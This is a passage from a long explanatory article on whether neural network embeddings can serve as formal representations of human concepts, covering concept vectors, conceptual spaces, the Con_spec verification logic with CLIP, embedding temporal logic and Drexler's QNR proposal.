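# Whether neural network embeddings can serve as formal representations of human concepts

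## What are embeddings and concepts, and what would a formal representation require?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input such as a word, an image or a recording. Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples, and in the process they come to assign similar lists to inputs that people regard as similar. The list for "apple" is much closer to the list for "plum" than to the list for "carburetor". Because of this, some researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have proposed that embeddings can serve as formal representations of human concepts, meaning mathematical objects that stand in for a concept in a theory, a measurement or a written requirement.

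The proposal is attractive because so few concepts have usable definitions. A digital image is a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write down a condition on those values that holds exactly when the picture contains a wheel, since wheels may be spoked or solid and may appear from the side, nearly edge-on or half sunk in mud. Harm is even harder to define. A fully formal requirement that a machine harm nobody would need a condition on the physical state of the world, but the arrangement of atoms in which someone breaks a leg has nothing obvious in common with the one in which someone loses their savings. Replacing "harm" with "injury" or "loss of welfare" does not help, because those terms also lack definitions. Yet people sort most cases of wheels and harm without trouble, and a network that has learned from their pictures and texts may have picked up some of that ability. If so, one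 could use what the network has learned where a definition is missing.

### From inputs to vectors

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose such a neuron receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels and has the weights 1 and −1. Brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.7. Equal brightnesses give 0, and so does a dark pixel followed by a bright one, because the function replaces the negative sum with zero. This neuron therefore detects edges that run from bright to dark. A neuron's output is called its activation, and the activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The next layer takes that vector as its input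 and computes another. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's errors.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) gives the usual description of the layers in a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and cows. Early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers detect fur, eyes and ears, and the last layer combines these into animals. The intermediate concepts are emergent because the network learns them without anyone labelling features such as fur in the training pictures. Language models start with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word. Later layers add information from the surrounding text, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.

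One input therefore has many embeddings. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) extracted embeddings from an image model called data2vec at the input and at each of twelve layers, with 768 numbers at each layer. Anyone who refers to "the embedding of a wheel" has to specify the model, the layer and the picture.

Vectors have a geometry. One can draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow on paper, and the same rules hold for 768 numbers, although no one can draw the result. A direction is what the vectors (3, 4), (6, 8) and (30, 40) have in common: they point the same way and differ only in length. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. One multiplies them entry by entry, adds the products, and divides by the two lengths:

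cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If the vectors for "robin", "goose" and "hammer" are (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3), each of length 5, then robin and goose have a cosine of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and robin and hammer have a cosine of (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. Doubling the robin vector to (6, 8) leaves both cosines unchanged but increases its distance from goose from 1.4 to 5.4. Cosine similarity also depends on where the zero point is. Subtracting the average of the three vectors from each, a common preparatory step, lowers the cosine of robin and hammer from 0 to −0.97, although the distances between the three points stay the same. How strongly a cosine indicates relatedness also depends on the number of dimensions. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues point out in *Why concepts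 are (probably) vectors* that two random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A cosine of 0.3 that would be unremarkable in two dimensions can therefore be a strong sign of relatedness in 768.

Much research on the inside of networks assumes that concepts correspond to directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is a network state that encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ and cᵢ is the vector for Cᵢ. The embedding of a photograph of a red wheel would then be the sum of a vector for red, a vector for wheel, and vectors for whatever else the picture contains. If those vectors are roughly perpendicular, one can measure how much "wheel" a state contains by how far it extends along the wheel direction. A direction that researchers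 take to represent a concept is called a concept vector. According to *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), they typically compute it as the difference between the mean activations on texts about the concept and on other texts.

### Three accounts of what a concept is

Whether a direction is the right kind of object to represent a concept depends on what concepts are, and philosophers and psychologists have not agreed about that. On the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, a bachelor is a person who is both unmarried and a man. This account carries over to embeddings fairly directly, because each condition can become a direction with a cut-off value, and the concept then covers whatever falls on the right side of every cut-off. However, the Stanford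 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) observes that there are too few successful examples of definitions and no uncontroversial ones. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and dozens of papers later they have not settled on a replacement.

Definitions also leave a body of psychological findings unexplained. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they agree more quickly that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. On the prototype account, a concept is a summary of its typical members, and an item falls under the concept if it is similar enough to that summary. The natural counterpart in an embedding space is a point and a measure of distance. The prototype account explains quick judgments well but considered ones badly. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, it resembles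 the raccoon prototype, but most people, including children, still call it a dog. Prototypes also combine poorly. People think of pet fish as brightly coloured, though typical pets and typical fish are not.

The raccoon case suggests that people rely on a small theory of what makes an animal the kind of animal it is. On a third account, then, a concept is a role, and its content comes from its connections to other concepts and the inferences it supports, much as "electron" gets its meaning from its place among "charge", "nucleus" and the rest of physics. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this sense. An embedding would then be only part of a larger system. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues illustrate the point with a computer that stores the fraction a/b as the pair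 (a, b). The pair represents the fraction only because the programs for adding and multiplying fractions treat a as the numerator and b as the denominator. By the same reasoning, a vector copied out of its network into a file represents nothing without the computations that use it.

If the content of a concept depends on the whole theory around it, as the role account holds, two people with different beliefs may not share any concepts, and neither may two networks with different training. One response to this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as pluralism, is that concepts have several kinds of structure for different jobs, such as prototypes for fast sorting and theories for reflection. Piantadosi and colleagues make a related proposal, that a single stored vector could serve all these jobs if different functions project it into different task spaces. Their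 proposal is about what vectors can do in principle and does not establish that the vectors in a given network do it.

### Concepts as regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a geometrical theory that fits embeddings more closely than any of these accounts. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) wrote that neural networks largely "lack a higher-level theory of representation" and proposed conceptual spaces to fill the gap. The axes of a conceptual space correspond to qualities, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Objects are points in the space, and the more similar two objects are, the closer their points. For example, walnuts taste more like hazelnuts than like popcorn, so in a space of tastes the walnut's point lies nearer the hazelnut's. Natural concepts are convex regions of such a space. "Blue" is a region of hues,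 saturations and lightnesses, and because the region is convex, any shade between two blues is also blue. Formally, if x and y belong to a convex region, so does every point tx + (1 − t)y with t between 0 and 1.

If one picks a prototype for each concept and assigns every point to the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are always convex. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so "blue and dark" is convex if "blue" and "dark" are. Their union need not be. The colour halfway between a blue and a yellow is neither, so "blue or yellow" is not convex. This may matter for harm, which seems to be a union of rather different things (injury, theft, humiliation), because a point between two harms need not be a harm. Some supporters of the geometrical approach have given up strict convexity for other reasons. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a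 Geometric Representation of Correlations*, replace convex regions with star-shaped ones that have blurred edges. A star-shaped region needs only a centre from which a straight line to any point in the region stays inside it.

The axes of a conceptual space have names, but the individual dimensions of an embedding have no agreed meaning. This doesn't matter for convexity, because a convex region stays convex when one rotates, stretches or shifts the space. Tětková and colleagues therefore looked for convex regions in models of images, speech, text, human movement and blood cells. They took pairs of inputs that a model assigned to the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two embeddings at a given layer, ran each point through the remaining layers, and counted how many came out in that class. A second score followed chains of neighbouring data points instead of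 straight lines, since the embeddings may lie on a curved surface. The scores were significantly above the random baseline in all five domains. Models also tended to recognise classes with more convex regions better after further training, though the correlations were small (0.22 and 0.24 for the two scores).

The result concerns only the shape of the regions. Straight-line convexity is automatic in the last layer, because a classifier's final step divides the space with flat boundaries, so the evidence comes from the earlier layers. The regions are also defined by the model's own predictions, so a model that labelled every wolf in a snowless picture as a husky could still have a perfectly convex region for "husky".

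### Two senses of "formal representation"

The husky example points to an ambiguity in the phrase "formal representation". It can mean any precise mathematical object, which includes every vector. One can add a list of 768 numbers to another, scale it and prove theorems about it, even if the numbers came from a random number generator and someone labelled them "harm". The phrase can also mean a correct formalisation, which has to apply where the concept applies. A vector's precision is not evidence that it is correct in this second sense, so its correctness has to be checked separately. Mathematicians, for example, accept the modern definition of a continuous function partly because they checked that it gives the expected answer for familiar curves.

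*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes a similar distinction between two uses of "representation". Engineers use the word for any internal encoding that helps a model do its task. Philosophers also ask what determines the encoding's content, and correlation cannot settle this. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in bad light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, with no mistakes. Both interpretations fit the record of when the state occurs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Many of the answers that Landau and Keren review appeal to the state's function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for.

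Methods that pick out a concept by examples face a practical version of the problem. Examples show only some of the things a concept applies to (its extension) and leave its meaning open. In Räz's example, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A vector that separates the basketball pictures from the others might represent basketballs or the colour orange, and it is equally well defined either way.

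### What a correct formalisation would have to do

At least six requirements follow from the uses people make of concepts. The most basic is right application, which means that the embedding should pick out the things that fall under the concept and leave out the rest. Freiesleben adds a condition about function. For example, a part of a model represents addition only if it is active when the model adds and removing it destroys the ability to add. The removal test is needed because a part might be active during addition without contributing to it.

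Concepts also have logical relations. For example, every dog is an animal, and nothing is both a square and a circle. Regions can represent such relations by their position. The region for "dog" can lie inside the region for "animal", and *Non-Zero Radius* (2026) describes how nested regions make parent-child relations explicit. Points and directions have no interior, so they need a further convention to represent one concept including another.

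A formal representation must also let concepts combine. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes them as elements that people recombine in deliberate thought, so someone who can think that birds fly can also use the concept of flying to think about other things. Adding vectors is not enough alone, because order doesn't affect a sum, and "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same one. One remedy is to multiply vectors entry by entry. To record that George Washington was born in Virginia, one can multiply the Washington and Virginia vectors, and dividing the product by the Washington vector then returns the Virginia vector. If several such facts are added into one vector, the division still recovers the answer, with some noise, because the vectors are random and so nearly perpendicular. But with random vectors, a robin is no closer to a goose than to a hammer, and Piantadosi and colleagues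 acknowledge that reconciling this technique with similarity remains work to be done.

Recoverability means that repeating the same procedure with other examples or another random starting point should produce the same representation. Without it, "harm" in a written requirement would refer to whatever the latest run produced.

The representation should also agree with its human users. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, which is a weak requirement. A stricter one would ask for agreement with many people, who may not agree among themselves. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) uses embeddings to measure how much of a meaning is shared and how much is idiosyncratic. When the idiosyncratic part is large, an embedding that matches the population average may not match any individual's concept.

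Finally, a formalisation should remain valid in new situations. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Networks sometimes fail at this in ways that people do not. In a well-known demonstration, noise too faint for people to notice changed a classifier's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon". Freiesleben reports one explanation, that networks rely partly on textures that people do not use but that predict the right answer in ordinary pictures. Such a network and a person give the same answers on ordinary pictures, so testing only on those pictures would not reveal the difference.

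## How could an embedding serve as a term in a formal language?

A formal language has a syntax, which determines what counts as a sentence, and a semantics, which determines when a sentence is true. The semantics must assign a meaning to every name. In arithmetic, "7" and "9" stand for numbers and "<" for a relation between them, so "7 < 9" has a definite truth value. A language for requirements on an image classifier can treat pixels and output labels the same way, since both are represented as numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, a common language for expressing logical properties of a network's inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) has since given it an exact syntax and semantics. Such a language can express the requirement that a picture keep its label when no pixel changes by more than one percent. But it has no term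 for "wheels", so it cannot express the requirement that the network label every picture with wheels and no ears as a vehicle.

An embedding could fill this gap by supplying the meaning of the word "wheels" in an ordinary logic or, more radically, by replacing the word.

### A logic of relative strength

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, introduced a logic called Con_spec in which embeddings supply the meanings. It has two kinds of basic statement. The statement predict(x, c) means that the classifier assigns image x to class c. The statement >(x, con₁, con₂), usually shortened to con₁ > con₂, means that the first concept is more strongly present in the image than the second. Longer sentences combine these with "not", "and" and "or", and the whole grammar fits on one line:

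E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

An implication A ⇒ B abbreviates ¬A ∨ B. The sentence predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears therefore means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. Mangal and colleagues use such sentences to check whether a classifier gives its answer for the right reasons.

Con_spec has no basic statement that an image contains wheels. It has a derived statement, hasCon(x, wheels), which holds if wheels are stronger in x than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this definition allows at most one concept per image, since metallic > wheels and wheels > metallic cannot both be true. A rule that begins "if the image contains metal and wheels" would then hold for every image, because no image can meet its condition. Mangal and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a concept only with concepts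 that are irrelevant to the image, but then someone has to decide in advance which concepts are irrelevant. Comparisons also don't show whether either concept applies. Barring an exact tie, a photograph of fog satisfies either wheels > ears or ears > wheels, even though it contains neither.

Whether a sentence is true depends on the classifier, the image and a map called rep, which assigns each concept name a function from images to numbers. Con_spec allows any such function, including another neural network. The sentence con₁ > con₂ is true of an image v exactly when rep(con₁)(v) > rep(con₂)(v). A classifier satisfies a sentence, relative to rep and a set B of images, if the sentence is true of every image in B.

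### Defining rep with captions

Mangal and colleagues took their functions from CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Its training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption a high cosine similarity. To get a vector for "metallic", they inserted the word into several dozen caption templates ("a photo of a metallic object", "a sketch of a metallic object" and so on), ran the captions through the text encoder and averaged the results. If t(con) is this average and g(x) is CLIP's embedding of image x, then

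rep(con)(x) = cos(g(x), t(con))

The procedure needs no labelled pictures of metallic things. However, it works directly only for CLIP. Another classifier has its own embedding space, and the cosine between one of its embeddings and a CLIP text vector means nothing. Mangal and colleagues therefore used an affine map, r(z) = Mz + d, in which the matrix M stretches and mixes the entries of an embedding and the vector d shifts the result. They chose M and d to minimise the average squared distance between the mapped embedding of an image and CLIP's own embedding of it. Writing f_enc(x) for the classifier's embedding, the new definition is

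rep(con)(x) = cos(M f_enc(x) + d, t(con))

If the mapped embedding equals CLIP's embedding for every possible image, the two definitions agree, and the alignment between the spaces is faithful as Mangal and colleagues define it. This faithfulness concerns only the match between the two networks, so both could still misrepresent the concept.

### Reducing the proof to the last layers

Proving something about every image in a set is hard when the network has millions of weights. The definition with the affine map makes it easier. One can divide a classifier into an encoder, which produces the embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a label. Both the label and every concept strength now depend on the image only through its embedding, so no sentence of Con_spec can be true of one image and false of another with the same embedding. Mangal and colleagues' theorem follows from this:

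(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (f_head, rep′, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", rep′ is rep without the encoding step, and f_enc(B) is the set of embeddings of the images in B. The proof is by induction on the length of the sentence. The two basic statements have the same truth value whether one evaluates them on an image or on its embedding, and "not", "and" and "or" preserve this. A verifier can therefore ignore the encoder and examine only the head.

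However, nobody can write down f_enc(B), so Mangal and colleagues replace it with a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each number in the embedding. If the box contains all the embeddings in f_enc(B), a proof for the box covers every image in B. A counterexample in the box is less conclusive, because it may not be the embedding of any image.

To check predict(c) ⇒ con₁ > con₂, a solver searches the box for a point that the head assigns to c but where con₂ is stronger than con₁. Cosines are nonlinear because they divide by the vector's length, but both sides of the comparison divide by the length of the same mapped embedding, so it cancels. If the head is a single linear layer, only linear inequalities remain. The solver can then also find the largest ε by which con₂ exceeds con₁, which measures how badly the rule fails.

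Two dimensions are enough to show the whole procedure. Let metallic be (1, 0) and ears (0, 1), and suppose that the classifier's embeddings need no mapping. Both concept vectors have length 1, so metallic > ears holds when z₁ > z₂. Let the box contain all points with z₁ between 0.2 and 0.9 and z₂ between 0.1 and 0.5, and let the head answer "truck" when z₂ ≤ 2z₁. To test the rule "truck implies metallic > ears", the solver maximises z₂ − z₁. It raises z₂ to its limit of 0.5 and lowers z₁ as far as the truck condition permits, which is 0.25. The rule thus fails, by at most 0.25, at the point (0.25, 0.5). (Moving further left to z₁ = 0.2 would force z₂ down to 0.4 and reduce the violation to 0.2.)

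Either of two changes makes the rule provable. The first shrinks the box so that z₁ is at least 0.55, which ensures that z₁ always exceeds z₂. The second keeps the classifier and the box but replaces the metallic vector with (0.6, 0.8). The metallic score is then 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, which exceeds z₂ whenever z₂ < 3z₁, and every point that the head classifies as a truck meets that condition. This proof is valid whether or not (0.6, 0.8) has anything to do with metal, so it applies to metal only as far as the vector tracks metal. Mangal and colleagues accordingly describe their verification as sound only with respect to the interpretation that rep gives to the predicates.

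### What the case study proved

Mangal and colleagues tried the method on RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes on which people have marked 18 attributes, such as wheels, ears and metallic. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the training photographs in the class had it. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave the comparisons that should hold for the class. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 72 comparisons, and the ten classes together have 522.

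The classifier was ResNet18, an image network that labeled 96.73 percent of the test photographs correctly. CLIP, which chose the class whose captions best matched the photograph, labeled 98.79 percent correctly. The affine map from ResNet18 to CLIP accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on the test photographs (R² = 0.786).

Before their proofs, Mangal and colleagues checked how often photographs of each class satisfied the comparisons for that class. The rates were consistently high, both with and without the map, except for comparisons that involved the attribute "text". This is evidence that most of the vectors are related to the attributes they are named after, but the test is coarse. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) lists wheels as relevant only to trucks and cars. A vector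 that detected "truck or car" would therefore pass every comparison about wheels, and it would detect "wheels" even in a photograph of a truck whose wheels were hidden by snow. The labels on individual photographs could be used to distinguish such a vector from one that detected wheels, but Mangal and colleagues used them only to draw up the comparisons.

For the proofs, they kept the comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of the training photographs, and they drew the boxes in three ways. The widest box for a class covered the embeddings of all photographs that ResNet18 assigned to it. A narrower one covered only the correctly classified photographs. For the third, they split each class into groups with similar patterns of neuron activity and gave each group its own box, eleven for trucks and ten for cars. The solver needed at most a few seconds per rule. Violations fell as the boxes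 became tighter. For trucks, rectangular > patterned came close to holding, while wheels > colored-eyes failed by much more. Every rule held in three of the small boxes, but each of those boxes contained only one point.

CLIP itself did no better. When Mangal and colleagues treated it as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case. The largest violations grew from about 0.3 to about 6 as the box widened from a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the mean to two. (Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so these figures also reflect the lengths of the embeddings, which the solver leaves out of the division.)

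The shape of the boxes probably explains much of this. A box limits each of the 512 numbers separately, so it contains points that combine the lowest value from one photograph with the highest from another, and the solver can pick the worst combination. Mangal and colleagues found that violations were often due to such noise, and they consider formally defining realistic images an important open problem. The case study shows that rules about named concepts are quick to check, but it proves very little about how ResNet18 recognises trucks.

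It also produced a counterexample to faithful alignment. ResNet18 labelled a photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP correctly labelled it a plane. When Mangal and colleagues passed ResNet18's embedding through the affine map and classified the result using CLIP's captions, they got "ship". The mapped embedding therefore differed enough from CLIP's own to change the label, and concept strengths computed from the two can also differ. This need not be a defect. CLIP's embedding is better for identifying what is in the photograph, but the mapped one may reveal more about how ResNet18 represents it.

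### Later uses of concepts in requirements

Hu and colleagues, who include most of Con_spec's developers, used this kind of disagreement to diagnose errors. They took images that ResNet18 misclassified and CLIP classified correctly. If the mapped embedding led to a different label from CLIP's own embedding, they attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder, and otherwise to its head. By this test, the encoder caused about 90 percent of the errors on images altered to fool the network, but only about 40 percent of ordinary errors. They also recorded the results of all 324 possible comparisons between attributes for each image and flagged new images whose pattern resembled that of earlier errors, with about 80 percent accuracy. They assume that the map is good, but if it loses information, the loss looks like an error in the encoder.

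Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, criticise the reliance on CLIP because captions can be ambiguous and text embeddings may not separate terms for visually similar things, such as "circle" and "octagon". Con_spec also uses only one layer, although simple visual concepts may appear in earlier layers and fade later. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose attaching a small linear classifier for each concept to a suitable hidden layer and training it on labelled examples. Each classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, combines these numbers. For example, if "red" has the value 0.9 and "octagonal" 0.8, "red and octagonal" can have the value 0.8 (the minimum) or 0.72 (the product).

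Dankworth and Schwalbe then look for the smallest change to an image that makes a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" false. An ordinary attack only has to remove the label "stop sign", but this one must also keep "red" and "octagonal" true. They prove that the outputs that count as a success are therefore a subset of those for the ordinary attack. They hypothesize that retraining on such images will make networks more robust. Their proposal also depends on rep. If the attack turns a sign grey and the "red" classifier still outputs red, the rule is false because a concept classifier has failed, and the network may have been right to drop the label.

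A model can also write the rules. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model proposes logical rules about images. A separate network turns each object in an image into an embedding, and the system uses these embeddings to compute how true a rule is. "Verify" has a weaker meaning here than in Con_spec, because the system evaluates a rule on given images and does not prove that it holds throughout a region.

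Robots need requirements that extend over time. Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, give the example of a rescue robot that should find a victim while avoiding fire. In their Embedding Temporal Logic an engineer supplies pictures of a victim and a fire, and an encoder turns them into target embeddings. With z for the embedding of the robot's current camera image, the requirement becomes

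F(dist(z, z_victim) ≤ ε₁) ∧ G(dist(z, z_fire) > ε₂)

where F means "at some time" and G "at all times". The distance can be any of several measures, and the cut-offs ε₁ and ε₂ turn it into a yes-or-no condition, which Con_spec's comparisons do without.

The results then depend heavily on the cut-offs. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a robot gripper that should not be holding an object. In four successive images, the distance to the nearest picture of an empty gripper was 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With a cut-off of 0.409, the monitor raised the alarm at the fourth image, in which the gripper had grasped the object. A cut-off of 0.40 would have raised it one image too early, and 0.43 would not have raised it at all. Kapoor and colleagues choose cut-offs from held-out examples, using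 a statistical method that limits the error rate if new cases resemble those examples. They call a monitor semantically correct if its verdicts always match those based on the true state of the world, and they found strong agreement between the two in several robot manipulation environments.

This definition is useful because it makes the relation between the formula and the world a separate requirement. That requirement is harder to meet, partly because a target picture shows more than the concept. For example, a robot that uses a picture of a burning kitchen to avoid fire may also avoid kitchens that are not burning. When Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues compared eight images of an indoor scene, the embedding distances separated the seating area by the fireplace from the dining area, but they also increased with small changes in viewpoint.

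### Embeddings in place of words

In these logics people write the formulas, or at least fix the grammar, and embeddings only give meaning to the terms. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that machines should use embeddings as the words of their own language. He calls the expressions of this language quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. A QNR is a graph whose nodes carry embeddings in place of words and whose links serve as syntax. According to Drexler's later post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, the links can also carry types or embeddings.

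"Dog bites man" could become a graph with nodes for the dog, the man and the biting, and links that mark who bites and who is bitten. Swapping the links gives "man bites dog", so the graph keeps a distinction that adding up word vectors loses. The dog's node could carry an embedding of one particular terrier instead of a general embedding for "dog", including details of its face and gait that would take paragraphs to describe. A later statement about the same animal can link to the same node, which avoids the ambiguity of "it".

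Drexler argues that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language, because embeddings can designate things that have no word as well as any word, and graphs can represent any grammatical structure as well as structures that grammar lacks. The argument shows that a suitable QNR could exist for any sentence, but not that a trained network would produce QNRs with the intended meanings. Drexler separates it from the stronger claim that QNRs would outperform natural language in practice, which the full report, *QNRs* (2021), discusses. One practical advantage is that a training procedure can move an embedding a tenth of the way from "dog" to "wolf" and test whether the result improves, while there is no word for that intermediate point.

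Drexler mainly wanted QNRs to provide a shared store of knowledge. Language models keep what they have learned in their weights, where facts are hard to find and correct. He imagined systems that would read human texts, translate them into QNRs, compare them with existing entries, and add or revise entries. Other systems would look up entries by similarity. If an entry about a drug's side effects were wrong, someone could correct it without retraining every system that relied on it. Drexler also hoped the store could contain detailed models of law, ethics and human preferences, which AI systems could consult when choosing actions.

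The store was also meant to support reasoning. In ordinary logic, one can match the pattern "X bites the man" with "the dog bites the man" and conclude that X is the dog, because the remaining symbols are identical. Drexler suggests matching by similarity instead, so that the pattern could also match "the terrier nips the postman" to some degree. People reason like this all the time, but formal proofs rely on the rule that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, and similarity does not follow that rule. If three vectors lie at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees and a match requires a cosine of at least 0.9, neighbouring vectors match, with a cosine of 0.94, but the outer two do not, with a cosine of 0.77. A long chain of approximate matches can therefore lead from dogs to something that is not an animal, so such a system needs rules for how much confidence to lose at each step.

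### Missing syntax and drifting meanings

Readers of Drexler's post raised a more basic difficulty. One asked for a brief mathematical definition of a QNR and could not find a syntax over embeddings that generalised both formal logic and natural language. A reader of *QNR prospects* (2022), a long review of the full report, raised the same question. This reader pictured a QNR as a detector for one concept and asked how a graph of such detectors could represent a Wikipedia article. The reviewer replied that Drexler intended rules of composition much more general than grammar's, but admitted having no clear answer. After reading further, the reader still could not identify a common core.

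Drexler's writings suggest why a definition is missing. *Language for Intelligent Machines* states that there is no sharp distinction between QNRs and existing combinations of vectors and graphs, and Drexler expected training to shape the representations without humans designing their details. This description is reasonable for a research programme but incomplete for a formal language. Without formation rules, one cannot tell whether a given graph is a sentence, and without a semantics, one cannot tell whether it is true. Con_spec can express far less, but its formation rules and semantics are both defined in half a page.

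Another reader pointed out that neither the post nor the prospectus mentions drift, although meanings change in natural languages as knowledge grows, and representations change in brains too. "Atom", for example, once meant something indivisible. Drift is more abrupt in a store of embeddings. Suppose an encoder represents "poison" as (1, 0), but after retraining it represents "medicine" as (1, 0) and "poison" as (0, 1). Every old entry about poison now reads as an entry about medicine, although no number in the store has changed. One could encode the original texts again, if they still exist, or fit a map from the old space to the new one. Such a map could be inexact. The one from ResNet18 to CLIP left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

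*QNR prospects* describes an initial hope that volunteers could give each Wikipedia entry a stable neural representation, one entry at a time. But adding concepts gradually appeared to lower the quality of the result, and the scheme seemed to need a standardised space and some central management. Drexler's idea of training systems to translate from natural language into QNRs and back might limit drift, because an entry's meaning would have to survive the translation back into words. This would work only for content that words can express, and much of the appeal of QNRs is in representing content that words can't.

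Drexler answered an objection that a commenter called "conservation of computation". Suppose a learning system works best with a complicated internal model that people cannot follow, and its designers force it to store its knowledge as simple graphs of understandable pieces. If it performs as well as before, the commenter argued, the complicated model has probably moved into the parts the designers left unconstrained. Drexler replied that this pictures AI as a single agent with a single search process. In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, many specialised systems share the store of knowledge, and opaque networks for skills such as conversation complement it. The reply gives a reason to expect a useful store even if some networks remain opaque. However, it does not remove the difficulty of reading the store, because those same networks write and interpret its entries.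 According to the post, in the worst plausible case people could recognise the topic of an entry (stars rather than molecules, say) while most of its content stayed opaque.

### Agents that exchange embeddings

The full report also proposed that agents use QNRs to communicate. Systems that pass vectors to one another now exist, mostly without Drexler's graphs. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work along with other uses of a language model's internal vectors. When two models communicate in text, the sender has to turn its internal state into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes a full pass through the network for each token, and the receiver has to turn the tokens back into vectors. Sending the vectors directly avoids this conversion and can preserve detail that words would lose. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, one token carries at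 most 16 bits of information. A vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits, though much of that may be redundant.

Yu and colleagues note the drawback that people can no longer read the messages. This hardly matters for the agents, since a message succeeds if the receiver completes the task. But completing the task is weak evidence about concepts, because the disjunction problem arises here too. A vector that makes another robot avoid a wet floor may stand for "wet", "shiny" or "turn left here". The receiver can also use the sender's space only if the two share a model or someone has trained a connection between them. A vector that works as a message between two such agents has a function in their joint system, as the role account of concepts requires, but a third agent or a person could not yet use it as a term in a specification.

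## How is a concept's vector extracted from a model?

Con_spec took its concept vectors from captions, which works directly only for models that embed text and images in one space. With other models, researchers run texts or images through the model, record the activation vectors at some layer, and compute a direction from them. There are several ways to compute this direction, and they can give different results for the same concept in the same model.

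### Difference of means

The simplest method needs two collections of inputs, one that involves the concept and one that doesn't. If H₁ and H₀ are their activations, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the concept vector as

v = (1/|H₁|) Σ_{h∈H₁} h − (1/|H₀|) Σ_{h∈H₀} h

Averaging evens out differences between individual texts, such as length, and the subtraction removes what the two collections share. Any other difference between the collections stays in the vector, even if it is unrelated to the concept. The collection without the concept, called the reference set, therefore affects the vector as much as the collection with it.

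Suppose a model's activations have two entries, the first tracking animals and the second snow, and texts about wolves average (2, 1). If the reference texts are about winter hikes and average (1, 1), subtracting their mean gives the vector (1, 0), which represents "wolf" as "animal". If the reference texts are instead about dogs and average (2, 0), the result is (0, 1), a perpendicular vector that represents "wolf" as "snow".

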